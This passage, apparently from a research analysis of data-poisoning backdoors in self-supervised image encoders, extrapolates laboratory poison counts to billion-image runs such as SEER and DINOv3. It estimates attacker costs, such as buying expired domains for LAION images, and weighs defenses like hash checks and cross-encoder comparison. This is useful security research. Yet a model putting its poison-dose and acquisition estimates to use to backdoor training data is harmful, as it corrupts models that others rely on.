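The one-weight model can illustrate this if we add a second weight, s, on the features of the dog itself. An encoder has no explicit target output, so let 1 stand for "has Rottweiler features". The model outputs w + s for a poison, which shows both dog and patch, and s for a clean Rottweiler. Suppose training moves both weights at the same rate, without decay. If every Rottweiler carries the patch, each weight ends at 0.5. If some Rottweilers are clean, training on them moves s toward 1, and the w needed to bring a poison's output to 1 shrinks. Long training ends with s = 1 and w = 0, however many poisons there are.

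Before that, w rises to a peak and then falls. The peak is about 0.27 when half of the Rottweilers carry the patch and about 0.08 when a tenth do. It depends only on the share of the target category that is poisoned. So as long as the number of passes doesn't fall, adding other categories gives a = 0, and enlarging every category in proportion gives a = 1.

SSL-Backdoor's steep gain from poisoning all of a category instead of half resembles this pattern, as does the early peak in the BYOL run that Tejankar and colleagues followed. The attacks on ten kinds of cat and on CIFAR-10's airplanes fit less well, because they apparently worked even though most of the target images were clean. A rigid patch may be much easier to learn than a cat or an airplane, which would raise the peak, but the two-weight model can't be used to estimate by how much. The model also doesn't apply to CorruptEncoder,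 which often keeps the patch and the object in separate views, so the object can't replace the patch.

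## Applying the results to billion-image pretraining

In the one-weight model, an attack needs fewer poisons when training makes more passes over the data. We can calculate from published recipes that large image encoders are trained for far fewer passes than the models in the ImageNet-100 experiments. An estimate for a billion images therefore has to account for the number of passes as well as the size of the dataset.

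### One pass instead of two hundred

The number of passes over a dataset is the batch size times the number of training steps, divided by the number of images. In *Self-supervised Pretraining of Visual Features in the Wild* (2021), Goyal, Caron and colleagues trained SEER, a convolutional network with 1.3 billion parameters, on a billion images. They used 122,000 steps with batches of 8,192, which makes one pass. A later version with 10 billion parameters, described in *Vision Models Are More Robust And Fair When Pretrained On Uncurated Images* (2022), was also trained for one pass.

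The newer encoders are vision transformers. *DINOv2* (Oquab, Darcet and colleagues, 2023) used 142 million images, most of them selected from a web crawl. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) used 1.7 billion, selected mainly from Instagram. *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning* (Fan, Tong and colleagues, 2025) applied the DINOv2 method to 2 billion web images to train Web-DINO.

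| Training run | Images | Batch size | Steps | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSL-Backdoor, MoCo v2 on ImageNet-100 | 127,000 | 256 | 99,000 | 200 |
| SEER (2021) | 1 billion | 8,192 | 122,000 | 1.0 |
| SEER (2022) | 1 billion | 7,936 | 126,000 | 1.0 |
| DINOv2 | 142 million | 3,072 | 625,000 | 13.5 |
| Web-DINO, standard run | 2 billion | 3,072 | 651,000 | 1.0 |
| Web-DINO, longest run | 2 billion | 3,072 | 2.6 million | 4.0 |
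| DINOv3, first stage | 1.7 billion | 4,096 | 1 million | 2.4 |

The step counts for Web-DINO and the ImageNet-100 run are calculated from the other columns. All the large runs come from Meta, so other developers' recipes may differ.

SEER took slightly more steps than the ImageNet-100 run, although its dataset was 7,900 times as large. Its batches were 32 times as large, so it processed 39 times as many images, counting repeats, but it used each image once instead of 200 times. In the one-weight model, the attacker therefore needs 200 times as many poisoned images if the developer raises the learning rate in proportion to the batch size, and about 6,400 times as many if the learning rate stays the same. The second increase is close to a constant poison rate.

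The 2.4 passes for DINOv3 are an average, and the number varied widely across the data. One batch in ten came from ImageNet-1k alone, so the encoder saw each of those images about 320 times and the rest of the data about 2.2 times. About 400 poisons in the ImageNet-1k part would get as many total exposures as the 650 poisons in the ImageNet-100 experiment. But ImageNet-1k is a fixed, older collection, so an attacker can't add poisons to it by posting pictures online.

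### From 127,000 images to a billion

The table below scales two laboratory doses up to a billion images: the usual 650 poisons, and the roughly 250 at which Noisy Alignment, one of the stronger attacks, passed a 50 percent success rate on ImageNet-100.

| Assumption | Scaled up from 650 poisons | Scaled up from 250 poisons |
|---|---|---|
| Constant poison rate (a = 1) | 5.1 million | 2.0 million |
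| a = 0.5 | 58,000 | 22,000 |
| a = 0.3 | 9,600 | 3,700 |
| Constant poison count (a = 0) | 650 | 250 |
| Constant exposures, one pass | 130,000 (650 × 200 passes) | 75,000 (250 × 300 passes) |

Each row is a conditional calculation, not a forecast. It gives the number of poisons that would reproduce the laboratory result if the row's assumption held over a 7,900-fold increase in data and nothing else changed. The laboratory result may itself have been weak. SSL-Backdoor succeeded 9 percent of the time with 650 poisons on MoCo v2, while CorruptEncoder reached 96 percent with the same number.

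The extrapolation spans a 7,900-fold increase in data, far more than the experiments covered. The language-model runs covered a 43-fold increase, and the step from ImageNet-100 to ImageNet-1k covered a tenfold one. Over a 7,900-fold increase, an error of 0.1 in the exponent changes the answer by a factor of 2.5.

The row for a = 0.3 has some support from both kinds of experiment. The main comparison of language models gives 0.3 as an upper limit, and the ImageNet-1k run suggests the same value if success is measured as a multiple of the clean encoder's false positives. The agreement is probably a coincidence, since the first figure is a limit and the second is a rough estimate from two runs. The ImageNet-1k results are also compatible with a constant rate.

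The last row is based on the hypothesis that the encoder must process poisons a fixed total number of times, whether it processes a few images repeatedly or many images once. On ImageNet-100, 650 poisons over 200 passes made 130,000 exposures, so a one-pass run would need 130,000 poisons. A run with DINOv3's average of 2.4 passes would need about 54,000, and one with DINOv2's 13.5 passes would need about 9,600. The Noisy Alignment runs had fewer exposures, 75,000, from 250 poisons over 300 passes. For a one-pass run, the hypothesis gives the same poison count as an exponent of about 0.59 on dataset size, although dataset size plays no direct part in it.

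The figure of 130,000 may be too high. In the BYOL run that Tejankar and colleagues followed, the backdoor reached full strength by pass 60, after 39,000 exposures. Part of that training was needed to make the encoder good enough for the attack to work at all. A billion-image run gets past that stage early, so most of its poisoned images would come after the encoder was good enough.

Training methods also differ in how many views of an image they take at each exposure. MoCo v2 takes two, SEER takes six and DINOv3 takes ten. If poisoning depends on the number of views rather than exposures, SEER would need about 43,000 poisons instead of 130,000. But most of the extra views are small crops, which often leave out a patch, so the actual reduction would be smaller.

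Attacks on other kinds of training needed far fewer exposures. The gibberish backdoor took about 250 in language models, and Bansal and colleagues' attack on CLIP reached 95 percent success with 4,800. In both attacks, the poisoned data directly includes the output the attacker wants, as a response or a caption, but image-only training data has no such output. The ImageNet-100 experiments can't show how much that matters, because they didn't vary exposures separately from the poison count. A useful test would compare a small set of poisons shown in every pass with a set ten times as large, with each poison shown in a tenth of the passes.

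### Poisons far apart

With 650 poisons in a billion images, about one SEER batch in 190 would contain a poison, and 99.5 percent of the poisons would be the only one in their batch. In the ImageNet-100 runs, an average batch contained 1.3 poisons. Spreading the poisons out probably helps the attacker a little, because language models needed more of them when the poisons were concentrated in fewer batches, and poisons that share a batch may interfere with each other in CLIP. The benefit disappears at higher doses, because an average SEER batch would contain 1.1 poisons if the dataset had 130,000.

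The long gaps between poisons may hurt the attacker more, because weight decay acts at every step. Web-DINO follows the DINOv2 recipe, with a learning rate of up to 0.00035 and a weight decay that rises from 0.04 to 0.2. Its optimizer, AdamW, shrinks each weight at every step by a fraction equal to the product of the two. With 650 poisons spread over 651,000 steps, a poison arrives about every 1,000 steps. At the full learning rate, weight decay shrinks each weight by 1.4 to 7 percent between poisons.

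Decay at these rates makes a large difference in the one-weight model. Without decay, 650 poisons bring the backdoor to 80 percent strength if each closes 0.25 percent of the remaining gap to full strength. With decay, each poison would have to close between 6 and 28 percent of the gap just to hold the backdoor at that level. Real encoders may lose less, because many of their layers normalize their outputs, which makes them insensitive to the overall size of the weights. Still, the calculation is a reason to doubt that a constant poison count carries over from short runs.

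### A tiny share of the target category

In the usual ImageNet-100 attack, half of the Rottweiler images carry the patch, and no other images do. In a large dataset, the patch can still appear only on Rottweiler images but on far fewer than half of them.

DINOv2's dataset includes the roughly 1,300 Rottweilers in ImageNet-22k, four similar web images for each of them, and 32 for each Rottweiler in ImageNet-1k. If all the web images show Rottweilers and few are repeats, the dataset has very roughly 48,000 images of Rottweilers, or one image in 3,000. Adding 650 poisons would put the patch on 1.3 percent of the Rottweilers. An attacker who wanted it on half of them would need about 48,000 poisons.

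DINOv3's recipe gives even more weight to the clean images. Training uses ImageNet-1k's Rottweiler images about 416,000 times in total, whereas it would use 650 poisons in the rest of the data about 1,400 times in total. Other Rottweiler images from Instagram would lower the patch's share further.

For SSL-Backdoor, this could be a serious obstacle. In the two-weight model, the patch's weight peaks at 0.27 when half of the Rottweiler images carry it and at about 0.01 when 1.3 percent do. The experiments are less discouraging for the attacker. The attack on ten kinds of cat worked with a tenth of the cat images poisoned, and CorruptEncoder worked when clean images of the target outnumbered the poisoned images two to one. The test closest to web-crawl conditions was on CIFAR-10, with 5 percent of the airplane images poisoned. None of these tests went as low as 1 percent, so the size of the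 effect at web scale is unknown.

### Larger transformers and different losses

DINOv3 has 6.7 billion parameters, and the Web-DINO models have between 1 and 7 billion. Larger models are probably easier to poison, judging by the CLIP runs of Carlini and Terzis and the language models of Hu and colleagues, but none of that evidence comes from image-only encoders with billions of parameters.

The effect of moving to transformers is harder to judge. The transformer that Tejankar and colleagues trained with MoCo v3 was clearly vulnerable, but in CLIP the patch needed a poison rate about ten times as high on a transformer as on a ResNet-50.

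Many users of these encoders will never run the largest model. Siméoni and colleagues trained smaller encoders to imitate the 7-billion-parameter one, a process called distillation, and a backdoor would also have to survive distillation to affect those users. A small encoder may copy the large one's response to the patch if the distillation images include poisons, but it has less opportunity to learn that response if they don't.

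The losses also differ from those in the laboratory. SEER uses SwAV, which assigns views to clusters and trains the network to predict one view's cluster from another view. DINOv2 and DINOv3 combine a loss that matches views with one that trains the network to fill in the features of hidden parts of a picture. Methods that match views were the most vulnerable on ImageNet-100, so the view-matching loss is probably vulnerable here too. The fill-in loss resembles that of a masked autoencoder, which largely resisted SSL-Backdoor. Fan and colleagues also trained masked autoencoders on their 2 billion images, and the ImageNet-100 results suggest that these would be harder to poison than Web-DINO.

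The small crops should weaken SSL-Backdoor but may strengthen CorruptEncoder. A small crop of a poisoned Rottweiler often shows the dog or the patch but not both. SSL-Backdoor almost stopped working when Saha and colleagues made sure that only one of two views had the patch. CorruptEncoder depends on pairs in which one view shows the patch and the other shows the object, and small crops could produce more of these pairs. Both predictions are inferences from smaller experiments.

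SwAV's clusters may also help the attacker. SEER has 16,000 of them, and the method spreads images evenly across them, so each gets the equivalent of about 62,500 images from a billion. A few hundred patched images are too few to fill a cluster, so they are grouped with ordinary pictures, perhaps of the same kind of dog. Grouping the patch with the target in this way is the aim of SSL-Backdoor.

### Forty thousand images for 60 dollars

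The poison counts in the extrapolation table mean little without an estimate of how many images an attacker could control. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) estimated this for several public datasets. LAION-400M, for example, is a list of 408 million image addresses with captions, so users must download the images from the original websites. Some of those websites' domain names have expired, and whoever buys one controls what later downloaders receive from it.

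At prices from July 2023, 60 dollars a year would have bought control of at least 0.01 percent of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images. For 1,000 dollars, the share would have been at least 0.05 percent, or about 200,000 images. For COYO-700M, a similar dataset, 1,000 dollars would have bought at least 0.1 percent, or about 750,000 images.

Whether a small budget is enough for the attack depends largely on the exponent relating the number of poisons needed to dataset size. Scaling 650 poisons up to a dataset of 408 million images gives 2.1 million at a constant rate, 37,000 with an exponent of 0.5 and 7,300 with an exponent of 0.3. Keeping exposures constant in a single pass takes 130,000. The 60-dollar attacker could cover every case except constant exposures and the constant rate, for which they would have about a fiftieth of the images needed. With 1,000 dollars, the attacker could also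 cover constant exposures, but would still have only a tenth of the images needed for a constant rate.

Carlini and colleagues call such attacks practical partly because earlier attacks on CLIP had often needed only 0.01 percent of the data. That comparison applies a percentage from one dataset to another, and it doesn't cover SSL-Backdoor, whose usual rate on ImageNet-100 is fifty times as high. Image-only training does remove one obstacle for an attacker who buys a domain. The captions in LAION-400M are fixed, which limits what the attacker can teach CLIP, but an image-only encoder doesn't use captions.

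The price also depends on where the images come from. SEER and DINOv3 used public Instagram posts, so an attacker would have had to get the poisons onto Instagram, and buying expired domains would not have helped. For DINOv3, Siméoni and colleagues started with about 17 billion moderated posts and kept about a tenth. If poisons were as likely to be selected as other posts, the attacker would have needed to post about ten for each one that reached the training set. Curation can also remove poisons or raise their share. Oquab and colleagues kept only one image from each group of near-duplicates, which can remove poisons, while retrieving images that resemble a chosen category can raise their share.

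Some of the weaknesses behind the 60-dollar estimate can now be fixed. After Carlini and colleagues contacted the maintainers, six datasets, including LAION-400M, began to publish cryptographic hashes, fingerprints that change when an image file changes. The most widely used download program added an option to check them. With the option on, the program rejects any image that a new domain owner has replaced.

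Checking hashes is optional, however, and it shrinks the dataset. Of the 3.3 million images in the original Conceptual Captions, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Websites had resized or re-encoded many of the others. Three large datasets released after the first version of the paper had no hashes at all. Hashes also can't be used to detect poisoned images that were already online when the maintainer first collected the dataset.

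Carlini and colleagues searched Conceptual Captions and LAION-400M for signs that someone had already carried out such an attack and found none.

### Evidence from large training runs

They also trained one CLIP model on a poisoned copy of LAION-400M, making 32 passes over the data. This run was larger than the YFCC runs with 15 million pairs, which were wrongly described above as the largest poisoned CLIP pretraining. The attack used no trigger. Like Carlini and Terzis's targeted poisoning, it tried to make the model misread particular images. For each of these images, the attacker chose 1,000 pairs with suitable captions and replaced their pictures with copies of the image.

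They attacked twenty images in the same run to save computing time. The attack tried to give ten of them a wrong ImageNet label and succeeded on six. It tried to make the safety filter of the image generator Stable Diffusion flag the other ten, which were harmless, and succeeded on nine.

A thousand poisons per target is 0.00025 percent of the dataset, or about 2.5 per million pairs. (An appendix prints a tenth of that percentage, apparently by mistake.) The smaller experiments by Carlini and Terzis used one per million, so the largest run had a higher poison rate, and its success isn't evidence against the required rate staying constant as datasets grow.

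We can still bound how fast the required number of poisons grows with dataset size. Three poisons in 3 million pairs succeeded 40 percent of the time, so a 60 percent success rate would have taken more than three. In 408 million pairs, that rate took no more than 1,000. If the two attacks are comparable, the required number grows as dataset size raised to a power below about 1.2, which is consistent with either a constant count (a power of 0) or a constant rate (a power of 1). Testing a second count, such as 100 poisons per target, would have been much more informative. The larger run does show that an attacker with a modest budget can plant errors in a model trained on hundreds of millions of pairs, at least when captions help.

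In the image-only experiments described above, the largest poisoned dataset is ImageNet-1k, with 1.3 million images. SEER's dataset was about 780 times as large, so these experiments provide no direct evidence at that scale.

Many studies of backdoors in large encoders consider an attacker who controls the pretraining, rather than one who can only add poisons to someone else's dataset. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), for example, designed the defense in *The Platonic Defense* against an attacker who controls the pretraining and then releases the encoder. Such an attacker can use as many poisons as necessary or alter the finished encoder directly, so a working backdoor doesn't show how many poisons would be enough when diluted in someone else's dataset.

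The defense compares a suspect encoder's features with those of other encoders, such as DINOv2 and CLIP, and treats differences as a sign of tampering. This works only if the other encoders are clean. Chen and colleagues assume they are, which is reasonable when one supplier has tampered with one model. Poisons on the public web are a harder case, because the same images could end up in the training data of several encoders. If a few hundred poisoned images were enough to plant a backdoor at any scale, the reference encoders might share the backdoor and produce features that match the suspect's.
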